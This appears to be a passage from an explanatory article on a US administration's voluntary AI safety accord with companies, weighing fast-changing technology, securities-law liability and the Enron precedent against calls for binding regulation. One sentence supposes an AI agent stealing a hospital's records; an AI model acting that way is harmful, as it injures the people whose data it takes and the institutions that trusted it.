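The December meeting was some evidence that officials can discuss specific dangers with companies without a law. Officials and companies went over recent discoveries by AI companies in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secret, and repeated the government's assessment that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

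### The argument over self-policing

The administration's main argument is that AI changes too fast for fixed rules. Vice President JD Vance praised its preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Kupor told Curi that the worst mistake would be to "assume a static set of knowledge" and build a regulatory scheme on it. Some evidence supports him. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the ideas in the House task force's December 2024 report had already been "rendered obsolete", and DeepSeek trained a leading model with far less compute than Biden's threshold fourteen months after he set it.

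These examples are good reasons to keep technical details out of a statute, but weaker reasons to have no statute. Congress can set a general duty and let an agency update the details, as several pending bills would do.

Kupor and other officials also argue that outside audits and direct reports to corporate boards have consequences under securities law as severe as those of traditional regulation. Once an auditor tells directors that a safeguard has failed, they can no longer claim ignorance. If the company then assures investors that the safeguard works, investors or the SEC can sue for fraud. Securities law already makes companies more candid. Anthropic's leaked prospectus, a document for potential buyers of its shares, warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

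But securities law protects investors, so a hospital whose records an AI agent has stolen could not use that law to recover its losses. A company can also meet much of its duty to shareholders by warning them about the risk of extinction, without making its models any safer.

The accord's four layers closely resemble the system that Congress imposed on corporate accounting in 2002, after the collapse of the energy company Enron. That precedent weakens the administration's case, because Enron already had an outside auditor and a board audit committee, and neither stopped the fraud. Congress responded by making internal controls mandatory, creating a body to inspect auditors, and setting prison terms for executives who knowingly certify false accounts. The accord includes no such inspections or penalties.

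Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, objected to the whole approach. He told NPR that the only way to reduce AI's harms was through "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race that pushes developers into unsafe decisions. The race is his strongest objection to a voluntary accord, because a company that delays a model after its auditor finds a problem may lose customers to a rival that checked less carefully or never signed.
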